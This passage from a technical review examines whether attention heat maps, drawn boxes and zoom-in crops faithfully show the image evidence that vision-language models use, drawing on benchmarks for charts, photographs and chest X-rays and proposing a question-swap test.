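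One observation comes closer to an experiment. ChartGemma first got the oil question wrong. When the prompt told it to extract the April price, then the August price, and then subtract, it gave the right answer, and the map put more importance on those two points. A faithful map would be expected to change with the answer in this way. But the new prompt also repeated the names of the months, which could have drawn attention to them by itself.

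Mini-VLAT is public, so models may have learned its answers in training. Dong and Crisan argue that their maps would reveal this, because a model that had memorized an answer would not highlight the right part of the chart. That holds only if the maps are faithful, since a model could attend to the right part, such as Japan's bar, and still answer from memory.

### Finding regions by removal

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) builds its heat maps from changes to the image instead of attention weights. The method adjusts a mask to find the pixels that most lower the probability of the answer when blurred in the original image, and most raise it when restored to a fully blurred copy. A penalty keeps the highlighted area small.

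Long answers need an extra step because many of their words do not depend on the image. Once a model has written the first part of "Leonardo da Vinci", it can complete the name with little information from the painting. The team therefore blurred the whole image and kept only the tokens whose probability fell most.

This step also identified answers for which no highlighted region could be faithful evidence. On the MMVP photographs, about a quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers lost less than 30% of their probability when the image was fully blurred. An attention map would still have a brightest spot for each of these answers. Xing and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer largely without the image, leaving 34% to 47% of the questions in their three main benchmarks.

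To compare maps, they removed pixels from the most to the least highlighted and averaged the answer's score as they went. The score is scaled from 1 for the original image to 0 for the blurred one, and a lower average means a better map. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on CV-Bench, a benchmark of photographs, their own maps averaged 0.40. T-MM, a method that weights attention by gradients much as Dong and Crisan do, averaged 0.87. Another method, IIA, did nearly as well as theirs on this model but much worse on another. It averaged 0.46 on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.66 on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, where the team's maps averaged 0.30.

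Part of the method's lead is circular, because it optimizes each map for almost the same quantity that the test measures. Still, the maps show that the other methods gave too low a rank to regions that had a much larger effect on the answer.

These regions often looked wrong to people. Xing and colleagues sorted 100 examples by whether the answer was right and whether the region was plausible, and found all four combinations. Models often failed spatial and reasoning questions even when the region was sensible. Cambrian-8B did well on counting questions, although its regions often did not match human intuition. On photographs with records of where people looked to answer a question, the overlap between the models' regions and the human ones was only about 0.01, and the two rankings of image areas had a correlation of about −0.2. The penalty on large regions partly explains the small overlap,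 but the negative correlation is harder to dismiss and suggests that agreement with people is a poor test of these maps.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, also searched for influential regions directly. Their method, EAGLE, divides an image into up to 64 irregular pieces. It ranks them one at a time, each time adding the piece that most improves the sum of two scores:

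- how probable the answer is when the model sees only the selected pieces
- how improbable it is when the model sees everything else.

In the title, "attend" refers to the regions this search finds, and "rely on" refers to whether a word depends more on the image or on the words before it.

The team compared EAGLE with TAM, which builds a map from the internal states of the image tokens. The test used words for objects in photo captions.

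| Model and method | Highest point inside the object's box | Average probability of the word during removal |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TAM | 18% | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, EAGLE | 81% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM | 54% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE | 78% | 0.21 |

The right-hand column favors EAGLE for the same circular reason, since EAGLE's search uses those probabilities. The location scores avoid this circularity because the search never uses the boxes. TAM's low location score on LLaVA-1.5 therefore looks like a failure of the map. EAGLE's regions show that LLaVA-1.5's word for the object did depend on the object, but the model's internal states were misleading about where the object was. EAGLE's map is better but takes much longer to compute, at about seven minutes per explanation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B compared with five seconds for TAM.

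In one photograph, InternVL3.5-4B failed to recognize a spoon partly hidden by a fork. EAGLE identified the head of the fork as the cause, and the model recognized the spoon after that area was removed. A map that marked only the spoon would have missed the cause of the mistake. Cases like this need some caution, because a search over many pieces of an image may find one whose removal changes the answer for accidental reasons.

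### Is attention the model's rationale?

In *VIGOR*, Chen and colleagues define a model's rationale as the image evidence it used during prediction and measure it with attention. The benchmark has 1,000 photographs with 31,433 masks for concepts including colors, textures, objects, actions and spatial relations. Each of 26 open models receives a photograph and a caption that mentions the concepts. For a concept such as "belt", the software averages the attention from that word to each image token over all heads and layers, then compares the result with the concept's mask.

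The main measure, average precision, is computed by ranking pixels from most to least attended and averaging the precision as more of the mask of annotated evidence is covered. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the most attended pixel lies inside the mask. InternVL3.5-14B had the highest average precision, 31.2%, and InternVL3.5-38B had the highest pointing accuracy, 38.7%. Random maps scored about 6% on both. Attention therefore locates the evidence better than random maps do, but the most attended pixel usually falls outside the mask.

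Chen and colleagues conclude that current models have limited "visual rationale correctness". This follows only if attention is a good measure of what the models used. That assumption also matters outside benchmarks, because some developers train models with rewards for heat maps that match the evidence, as in *Saliency-R1* (2026).

Researchers argued about the same premise for text models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that replacing a model's weights with very different ones often gave nearly the same prediction. If we could move attention from the printed 300 to the 2023 bar and still get "2023", the original weights would hardly seem to explain the answer.

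Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation, so a second set of attention weights does not refute the first. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input while leaving the rest of the model fixed, although a model learns the two together. They argued that whether attention counts as explanation depends partly on what the explanation is for.

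The reply is right that a model may have used the number even if it could have used the bar. But this answers only one objection to treating attention as evidence of what the model used. It gives no reason to believe that the most attended region was the one that mattered. To test that, researchers need to intervene on the image or the model.

*AnswerMap* (2026) reports such a test on multimodal models. The team used questions from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and their relations. For each question that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered correctly, they covered the most highlighted eighth of the photograph in gray, then counted how often the answer changed. AnswerMap makes its own maps by showing the model one horizontal or vertical strip at a time and asking whether the strip contains what the question is about.

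| Source of the map | Answers changed, TextVQA | Answers changed, GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention (T-MM) | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, selected layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Random region | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention maps did better than chance on TextVQA but not on GQA, and adding gradients improved them considerably. The best maps came from asking separate questions about strips of the image, not from the run that produced the answer, so access to a model's internals does not by itself make a map more faithful.

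Attention maps may do better than these results indicate. The team used examples from one of its other benchmarks to choose a layer, scoring each map by whether it was high at the point the model itself gave for an object. On that benchmark, the chosen layer did worse than the last layer, which suggests a better choice was available.

Better choices do seem to exist for some models. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a system with a visual grounder. Masking the regions that received most of the grounder's attention lowered accuracy on the V* photographs from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the attended regions mattered, though V* is a favorable case because the information needed to answer each question is usually in one place.

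*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether focused attention predicts a correct answer, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 questions, mostly about photographs. Correctness had almost no correlation with the number of clusters in the attention map (0.001) or the spread of attention (−0.012). Yet masking the 30% most attended patches lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. These results are compatible, since a model can need the patches it attends to and still misread them. The drops are hard to judge without a comparison, because masking 30% of an image at random would also remove evidence.

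There is also direct evidence that a model can attend to a region without using it well. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that the deep layers of several models often focused on the right evidence even when the answer was wrong. Highlighting that evidence in the input improved the answers without further training, so the region contained information the models could use but often had not used the first time.

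Chen and colleagues accept much of this in their discussion of VIGOR's limitations, where they describe attention as "not a complete causal explanation of model behavior". VIGOR's scores do have some connection with behavior, since average precision correlated at 0.70 across 16 models with performance on benchmarks that test whether models invent visual details. But better models may simply do better on both, and across eight models that wrote their own captions, caption quality correlated at only 0.18 with map quality.

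### Bad maps and badly grounded answers

When a heat map misses the evidence, the model may have used the wrong part of the image, or the map may have failed to show the part the model used. VIGOR's results suggest that much of the mismatch comes from the choice of map. Chen and colleagues repeated the benchmark with Grad-CAM, a gradient method, and with LogitLens, which translates the internal state of each image token into words. The table shows average precision for the same photographs and captions.

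| Model | Attention | Grad-CAM | LogitLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 31.2% | 17.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25.2% | 19.9% | 13.8% |

The model's use of the image can't have changed between columns. Even the ranking of which model grounds its words best depends on the method. Qwen3-VL-2B had the best Grad-CAM score of any model tested, but 17 models scored higher on attention.

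The team preferred attention because it agreed best with the masks, but some of the masks were themselves made from attention. Existing datasets supplied 18,038 masks. For the rest, several tools proposed masks and three models voted on them. One of the tools averaged attention maps from other multimodal models, and its proposals were most successful for colors, edges and similar concepts. This could favor attention in the comparison, but it does not explain the whole lead, because attention also did much better on objects, where InternVL3.5-14B scored 36.9% with attention and 21.0% with Grad-CAM.

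Averaging may also hide good information. VIGOR's maps combine every head and layer, although average precision was highest in the middle-to-late layers and fell sharply near the end. Experiments by Schaumlöffel and by Gandikota and their colleagues found that a few heads were mostly responsible for locating an object or a panel, and averaging over the whole model would nearly erase their signal.

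This offers another explanation for why training on grounding raised the average precision of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's maps by only 0.2 points and their pointing accuracy by only 0.4 points. Two other training methods, including the one behind ViGoRL, each raised the average precision of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's maps from 28.4% to 28.6%. Chen and colleagues suggest that such training may improve what a model writes without changing the evidence it uses. The training may also have changed a few important heads, with little effect on the average.

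In VIGOR's main test, the maps show a model's attention to the image while it processes a caption written by GPT-5.4, rather than while it writes its own. When eight models wrote their own captions, average precision rose from 27.9% to 38.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to models mentioning things they can easily recognize, so the two scores cover different concepts.

A removal test can help distinguish an unfaithful heat map from an answer based on the wrong evidence. Suppose a heat map of the sales chart highlights the legend. If hiding the legend doesn't change the probability of "2023", but hiding the bars and their printed values makes it much lower, the map is unfaithful and the model used the right evidence. If the results are reversed, the map is faithful and the model used the wrong evidence. If neither change affects the probability, the model may have answered without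 the figure, or the same information may appear elsewhere.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) combines such tests on chest X-rays. The team compared heat maps with regions marked by radiologists and with misplaced boxes as controls, then covered the image one patch at a time to see whether the highlighted patches affected the output. Every multimodal model failed at least one of the three tests. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all of them, so the tests were possible to pass.

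## What follows when a region is very broad or ignores the question?

A highlighted region can contain the evidence and still explain very little, because of either of two defects that can occur separately. The region may be so broad that most of it is irrelevant (low precision), or it may barely change when someone asks a different question about the same figure (low question sensitivity).

If the 2023 bar is the evidence, a box around the whole 800 by 600 sales chart has a recall of 100% but a precision of 18,000 / 480,000 = 3.75%. Recall alone can't show that the box is too broad, because any region that contains all the evidence has perfect recall. The IoU of such a region equals its precision, so overly broad regions are easy to spot in published results.

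Measuring question sensitivity takes at least two questions. Suppose someone asks "What were sales in 2021?" and "What were sales in 2023?", and the evidence for each is the bar for that year. The bars are spaced 120 pixels apart. The 2021 bar is 60 pixels wide and 120 pixels tall, and runs from 180 to 240 on the horizontal axis of the image.

| Type of region | Marked for 2021 | Marked for 2023 | Precision, 2021 | Precision, 2023 |
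|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, follows the question | 2021 bar | 2023 bar | 100% | 100% |
| Narrow, unchanging | 2023 bar | 2023 bar | 0% | 100% |
| Broad, follows the question | Left half of chart | Right half of chart | 3% | 7.5% |
| Broad, unchanging | Whole chart | Whole chart | 1.5% | 3.75% |

Someone who asks only about 2023 cannot tell the first two rows apart. The third row looks poor on precision, but its regions at least point to the correct side of the chart.

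### Broad regions on chest X-rays

Strong evidence about breadth comes from medical images. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built MedGround-Bench, a benchmark that uses a region as the reference only if the model's answer depended on it. They began with 6,170 questions from three datasets, each asking whether an X-ray shows evidence of a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung. Experts had already boxed every finding. For each of six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families, the team kept a question only if it passed three steps:

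1. The model answered correctly.
2. An X-ray editing model, RadEdit, removed the finding from the expert's boxes, and the answer flipped.
3. RadEdit changed the area outside the boxes in two different ways, and the answer stayed the same both times.

Only 1.4% to 20.3% of questions passed, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model reasoned before answering. When the models answered directly, 1,880 of 37,020 model-question pairs passed, or about 5%. When they reasoned first, 2,060 passed.

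The first step can let lucky answers through, because every question concerns a finding that is present and "yes" is always correct. Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions from the ImaGenome dataset correctly, but only 3% passed all three steps. It may often have answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered only 58% correctly, but 20% passed all three.

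The team then tested 11 existing ways of finding the region behind an answer and a new one, MedFocus. The table shows results for direct answers, averaged over models. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the three datasets.

| Method | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 8–39% | 100% | 8–39% |
| Grad-CAM | 12–45% | 69–81% | 9–34% |
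| Attention from one head | 11–48% | 19–24% | 7–16% |
| Occlusion | 22–60% | 37–44% | 14–22% |
| Boxes written by the model | 3–15% | 12–18% | 2–8% |
| MedFocus | 16–65% | 73–80% | 15–54% |

The boxes from gradient-weighted attention contained essentially all the evidence, but their precision was low and almost identical to their IoU on every dataset, so they probably covered most of each X-ray. The method still had the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on two of the three datasets. Xiong and colleagues do not report a score for a box around the whole image, which would show how much of this result required a heat map.

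The written boxes had the opposite problem and missed most of the evidence. Some of these failures may come from the coordinate format, as they did with documents.

### How the threshold changes the result

To compare a heat map with an expert's box, researchers must choose the score above which a pixel counts as highlighted. For the main comparison, Xiong and colleagues kept the top tenth of each map's nonzero values and drew a box around each connected patch. The box can be much larger than the patch. If the top tenth of a line chart's map follows a line from one corner of the plot to the opposite corner, the box covers the whole plot.

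A fixed threshold might have been unfair to some methods, so the team also tuned the threshold for three of them on 144 separate questions, choosing the value that gave the highest IoU for each model. For attention from one head, average IoU rose from 14% to 25% and recall from 23% to 70%, while precision fell from 35% to 31%. IoU and recall also rose, and precision fell, for occlusion and integrated gradients, another gradient method. Both reached IoUs of about 26%.

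Gradient-weighted attention also had an average IoU of about 26%, weighted by the number of questions in each dataset. All three tuned methods therefore had about the same IoU as a method that highlights nearly everything. They were somewhat more precise, at 31% to 38% compared with about 26%, so their maps contained some information about location. But choosing a threshold by IoU favored broad regions here, because the evidence often covers much of the X-ray.

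### Testing named regions

MedFocus limits its choices to parts of the body. It starts with 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and finds them by matching the X-ray to a normal one with known regions. It then blacks out a box around each region in turn, and around four pairs such as both lungs. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the effect of blacking out region c is

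Δ(c) = Σₜ max(0, ln p(yₜ | original) − ln p(yₜ | c blacked out))

where each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. The region with the largest effect becomes the highlight.

If no region lowers the probability of the answer by more than a quarter, MedFocus highlights the whole image. For a one-token answer, a fall from 0.90 to 0.60 leaves two thirds of the original probability, so MedFocus would select that region. If the largest fall were only to 0.70, which leaves 78%, MedFocus would highlight the whole image. A box around the whole image therefore means that no single region mattered enough. That is useful information, but readers could easily mistake the box for a claim that the model used the whole image. A message that no region was found would be clearer.

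Blacking out the region MedFocus selected lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 when an area of the same size elsewhere was blacked out. This comparison favors MedFocus because it selects regions by this kind of effect. MedFocus also has an advantage on ImaGenome, which supplied its 11 regions and its reference X-rays. Its IoU was 54% on ImaGenome but only 15% on VinDR-CXR. For small findings such as nodules, it often highlighted an entire lung because it had no smaller region to choose.

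### What carries over to charts

The same filter would reject many chart questions. For example, the reference region for "Which year had the highest sales?" might be the 2023 bar. Shortening that bar might not change the answer if the printed 300 remains, so the question could fail the second step. Raising the 2024 bar, which is outside the region, to 340 would change the answer, so the question would fail the third step. "What were sales in 2023?" would do better if the reference region included both the bar and its number.

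The X-ray results probably also understate how imprecise a broad region would be on a chart, because much chart evidence is tiny, such as a point on a line or an entry in a legend. The filter also seems to favor questions with spread-out evidence. In ImaGenome, questions with evidence in more than two body regions made up 28% of the original set but 45% of those that passed. This may be because removing more of the image is more likely to flip an answer.

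The models were also fairly small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and answered only yes-or-no questions about low-resolution images. Their exact scores are therefore weak evidence of how a current commercial model would do on a chart. The method should transfer to charts better than the scores do. Researchers could redraw a chart with one value changed to verify that a reference region mattered before using it to score highlights.

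### Prompts and formats that produce large boxes

Some boxes are large because developers asked for large boxes. In *ConceptFormer*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a system that finds relevant document pages. They used Qwen3.6-Plus to mark the evidence on each training page, with the instruction "When unsure, use larger boxes to ensure completeness and readability." They also required each region to contain enough information to answer the question, and for charts they asked for the legend, axes, units and titles. On the sales chart, a box that followed these instructions would cover nearly everything.

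This is reasonable for ConceptFormer, which uses the boxes only during training, to decide how many tokens to devote to the evidence, and does not present them as explanations. The instruction also did not make every box large. The median training example needed 50 tokens, and about 8% needed more than 256. But a model trained on these boxes to highlight its evidence would probably learn to include the surrounding material too.

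Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *VGR*, trained a model on enlarged boxes. The model writes a box while it reasons, and the software retrieves the stored image tokens from that region. About 36,000 of the 158,000 training examples came from the chart datasets ChartQA and DVQA. The team expanded the boxes to keep the context around each target, and one of its prompts asked for "larger and more significant areas".

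Including context is useful because a bar may be impossible to identify without its label. But a margin lowers precision more when the target is small. A margin of 20 pixels on every side would lower the precision of a box around the 2023 bar from 100% to 53%. Around a legend line 30 pixels wide and three high, the same margin would lower it to 3%. In either case, the extra area would reflect the training data and would not mean that the model had used more of the chart. Some developers instead reward models for small crops, which creates other incentives.

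The output format can also force a box to be broad. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Wider and Think Deeper*, argue that methods limited to one box do badly on complex questions, such as which of several countries had the highest GDP growth in 2019. They say the box tends to be either too small to include enough information or too big to separate the useful parts from the rest. They illustrate this problem but don't measure how often it occurs.

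In the sales chart, answering "How much higher were sales in 2023 than in 2021?" requires two bars with a combined area of 25,200 pixels. The smallest single box around both covers 90,000 pixels, including the whole 2022 bar, so its precision is 28%, compared with 100% for two separate boxes. In the team's own dataset, which it selected for complexity, about 39% of the infographic questions and 18% of the document questions had more than one region.

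Models can also mark too much when they are free to mark several regions. *Helping Figures Tell their Story!* (Mondal, Baghirov and Boyd-Graber, 2026) studies highlights that accompany spoken explanations of architecture diagrams, which show a system's parts and the connections between them. When a model chose regions without restrictions, its excess highlighting rate was 0.34 to 0.41, depending on the part of the explanation. The paper's own system, MINARD, had rates of 0.09 to 0.14.

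MINARD matches each sentence to printed labels in the diagram, then considers only the shapes near those labels. Without the label-matching step, average precision fell from 0.70 to 0.31 on a smaller set of diagrams. Mondal and colleagues write that the other systems highlight too much when uncertain, but the rates do not show that uncertainty was the cause. Comparing the size of each box with the probability of the answer would test this. If boxes grew as the probability fell, a large box could be a useful warning. The study excluded charts, so its rates may not apply to them.

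### The question-swap test

To test question sensitivity, a researcher asks several questions about one figure and compares the regions:

1. Choose questions whose evidence lies in different places, and write a second version of each with the same meaning.
2. Record the answer and region for every version, with the figure unchanged.
3. Compute the average IoU between regions for different questions, and between regions for two versions of the same question.
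4. Score the regions against the evidence, then do the same for boxes drawn without using the question.

The main result is a difference:

question effect = average IoU for reworded questions − average IoU for different questions

The score is near 1 if the region moves with the evidence and stays in place when only the question's wording changes. It is near 0 if the region never changes, or if it changes just as much when only the wording does.

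The reworded versions are necessary because wording can move attention even when the evidence stays the same, and a researcher could mistake that change for a response to the evidence. *Tinted Frames* (2026) reports that questions that limit the form of the answer reduced attention to the image, shifted it from relevant regions to unrelated ones and spread it more widely. Changing how the question was framed altered attention about three times as much as changing the instructions.

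The fourth step needs at least three baselines: a box around the whole figure, a box in the center, and the box the model draws most often. In the example below, the questions are about sales in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and the evidence for each answer is that year's bar. The central box is 400 by 300 pixels, and the most common box surrounds the 2023 bar. The last row shows a model that picks the correct bar each time but places the box half a bar's width to one side.

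| Region | IoU, 2021 | IoU, 2023 | IoU, 2024 | Average | Overlap between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chart | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Central box | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Always the 2023 bar | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Correct bar, misplaced box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same average IoU, although one region never changes with the question and the other always does. They can be told apart by measuring how much the regions for different questions overlap. Always highlighting the most common box can score an even higher average IoU on a benchmark where many questions are about the highest value.

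MedGround-Bench shows why this baseline matters. MedFocus selected the left lung for 75% of the ImaGenome questions that the models answered directly, and the right lung for 74%. Xiong and colleagues explain that most of the questions concern the lungs. Since 767 of the 804 have evidence there, MedFocus may be right to choose the lungs so often. But a fixed box around both lungs might also score well, so the results do not show how much MedFocus gains from responding to each question.

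*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test on figures from computer vision papers. Each of its 309 questions shows two to four outputs of competing methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The correct answer is the one the source paper claimed was best. When six models were given the same images with a more general question, "Which output is better overall?", they kept 86% to 97% of their accuracy. With blank images, their accuracy fell to about chance. Together, these results suggest that the models were using the images but hardly needed the criterion.

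The team also trained its own judge from Gemma-4-E4B, and the judge's attention changed little from one criterion to another. This may not be a defect, because comparing several outputs requires looking at all of them, whatever the criterion. Also, the correct answer was always the authors' own method or a variant of it, which may be best on several criteria. A chart test can avoid this ambiguity by using questions whose evidence is in different parts of the chart. Researchers could find these in the RADAR dataset by selecting pairs of questions about the same chart whose evidence boxes do not overlap.

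Heat maps may fail a question-swap test because of attention sinks, tokens that receive high attention whatever the question. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025) reduces this effect by measuring how much attention rises from one word of the question to the next, instead of averaging attention over all the words. Suppose a background token has a weight of 0.20 at every word, while a token on the 2021 bar rises from 0.01 to 0.06 at the word "2021". An average would highlight the background, but the new map would highlight the bar because only the bar's weight increases. This method could hide useful evidence that gets steady attention, such as an axis the model needs for every question.

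### Why an unchanging region cannot explain different answers

Suppose a model reads a bar chart with no printed values. It correctly answers "120" for 2021 and "300" for 2023, and marks the same region both times. When a researcher redraws the chart with one of those two bars changed, only the answer for that year changes.

If a highlight is faithful, edits inside it should change the answer and edits outside it should not. Two edits and two questions give four predictions. If the highlighted region is the same for both questions, it gives the same prediction for both whenever the same edit is made. But each edit actually changes the answer to only one question, so one of its two predictions must be wrong. Any region that stays the same therefore gets exactly two of the four predictions wrong, whether it covers the whole chart, one bar or the legend.

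This argument holds only if the answers depend on different evidence. If a model answers "300" to both questions because it always reads the tallest bar, an unchanging box around that bar may be faithful. The box would then correctly show that the model was ignoring part of the question. Researchers should therefore check how edits change the answers before they treat an unchanging region as a defect.

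One objection is that the same region can hold the evidence for two questions. "Which year had the highest sales?" and "What was the highest value?" can both depend on the 2023 bar, in which case a good highlight should not move. This is a problem with the choice of questions, and a researcher can solve it by comparing how much the regions overlap with how much the evidence overlaps. High overlap between regions is correct when the evidence is identical and a failure when it is entirely separate.

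The objection about overall trends is harder to answer. The answer to "Did sales generally rise?" depends on all four bars, so a broad region is appropriate. Even the tightest single box around them has a precision of only 40%, because it includes the spaces between and above the bars. Low precision on such questions is therefore partly due to the shape of the box.

A broad region may be more faithful than a narrow one. The candlestick forecasts tended to follow the overall price trend, so a box around the whole plot would have been more accurate than the candles the models named, though it would have looked less informative. Still, a model that marks the whole plot for a question about a trend should mark a smaller region when asked for sales in 2021. Testing both kinds of question shows whether the model marks a broad region because the question requires it.

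A region that changes correctly with the question can also be unfaithful. ChartLens, for example, should mark a different bar for each year, regardless of how the answering model worked. The word-by-word heat maps of Dong and Crisan may move from one label to another just because the words match. *AnswerMap* tested whether a strong peak in its maps predicted that Qwen3-VL-4B needed the image to answer correctly. The prediction scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, even though the maps in its examples settled on the part of the image the question was about. A map can therefore follow the question closely even when the model could have answered without the image.

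### Changing the model instead of the question

An older check holds the image fixed and scrambles the model. Adebayo and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their reasoning is easiest to follow with a model that has two inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The gradient of f is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient has to change if someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. A heat map that stays the same after this replacement cannot depend on what the model learned.

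The team replaced a trained model's weights with random values, all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights.

A second check compared a properly trained model with one trained on shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the result for an image of a handwritten zero, where most methods produced similar-looking maps for both models. Only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks. The similar maps could look sensible because they followed the shape of the digit. On a chart, a map that outlined every bar would look equally sensible for any question and any model.

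The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. For some methods, maps that looked much the same to a person differed on numerical measures. A question-swap study that relied on a single similarity measure could have the same problem, so it should show example maps alongside the scores.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of the original conclusion, arguing that the results of the weight test depend on the task and the images. When a picture contains one obvious object, a trained model and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper instead used images with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate model to identify each. The maps then highlighted the object each model had learned to identify and looked different from a random model's. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

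The revised check closely resembles a question swap, because the image stays the same while the task determines which part matters. It suggests that a map can look generic because the test offered only one sensible region to highlight. This is another reason to test with charts that contain several possible pieces of evidence, and with questions that need different ones.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomization checks to heat maps for models that draw boxes around objects. These checks do not carry over to boxes that a multimodal model writes as text, because with random weights the model would produce meaningless text instead of coordinates. The checks also require access to the weights, which most commercial developers do not provide. A question-swap test works with any model that can answer a question and mark a region.

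## When a model zooms in before answering, does the crop change the answer?

A crop looks like better evidence than a written box because the model chooses a region and receives the enlarged pixels as new input before answering. If a model crops the top of the 2023 bar in the sales chart and then answers "2023", most readers will assume the answer came from what the crop showed.

Because the model zooms in before it answers, the crop can affect the answer, but it may not. Researchers can check by replacing the crop with a different image and letting the model continue.

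### How the loop works

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualNeedle*, a benchmark of tiny details in crowded scenes, describe the loop as follows:

1. The software gives the model the question and the full image, which becomes the first in a list of views.
2. The model either answers or requests a crop. A request names one of the views and gives the coordinates of a box.
3. If the model requests a crop, the software cuts out that region and adds it to the list.
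4. The request and the crop join the history, and the model returns to step 2 with all of it available.
5. The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of requests, which is 100 in VisualNeedle.

A crop helps most when the software shrinks the full image before the model receives it, because cropping the original restores the lost detail. The sales chart reaches a model like Qwen2.5-VL at almost its full size, so enlarging the 2023 bar would spread it over more tokens without adding detail.

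The model can answer without using the crop, because its context also contains the full image and any guess it wrote while requesting the crop.

### Replacing the crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, represent this loop as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For an image I, a question Q, requests T, returned crops O and an answer Y, three routes lead to the answer:

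- (I, Q) → Y: the model answers from the full image.
- T → O → Y: the request brings back a crop, and the content of the crop affects the answer.
- T → Y: making the request affects the answer, whatever the crop contains.

Writing a request to zoom in can affect a model's answer, whatever the crop shows. A model that writes "I will zoom in on the tall 2023 bar to confirm" may become more confident in "2023" just because it wrote that sentence. The crop counts as evidence for the answer only if its content affects the answer.

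The team either turned cropping off, replaced every crop during a run, or replaced a single crop while keeping everything before it the same. They tested six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks of fine visual detail: V*, HR-Bench at two resolutions, VisualProbe and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The table shows accuracy on the V* photographs. The random crops had the same shape as the ones the model requested but came from elsewhere in the same photograph.

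| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the limit | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% | n/a |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% | n/a |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% | n/a |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% | 36.6% |

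Cropping raised accuracy on V* by 0 to 6.9 points. The range was wider on the other benchmarks, from a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite to a gain of 21.3 for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe.

Replacing the models' own crops with random ones changed accuracy on V* by +0.5 points for DeepEyes and −1.0 for Thyme. The DeepEyes result is more informative because DeepEyes made about one crop per question, while Thyme averaged only 0.1, which left hardly anything to replace. The content of DeepEyes's crops evidently made no difference to its overall accuracy. In 2025, Liu, Pan and colleagues had also found that replacing crops in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner barely affected their answers.

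Mini-o3 lost 64.2 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7, but these drops may overstate how much the models depend on the crops, because many runs ended without any answer. The models often detected that a crop did not match their request and requested another, which was also random. Mini-o3's average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 requests per question. The limit was 12, and a run that reached it without an answer counted as wrong.

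Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, but when a run reached the limit, they told the model that it could make no more crops and had to answer. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy recovered to 73.0%, 18.1 points below its accuracy with real crops. Mini-o3's accuracy recovered only to 36.6%, 51.2 points below its own accuracy with real crops.

The remaining drops still overstate how much correct answers depend on good crops. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no crops, so losing useful crops should have lowered its score by only about seven points. The other 11 points of its drop probably come from misleading crops and a long history of failed requests. Mini-o3 did less than half as well with random crops and a forced answer as with no crops. The content of a crop clearly affects these models' answers, but a large drop from wrong crops does not show that good crops were necessary for a correct answer.

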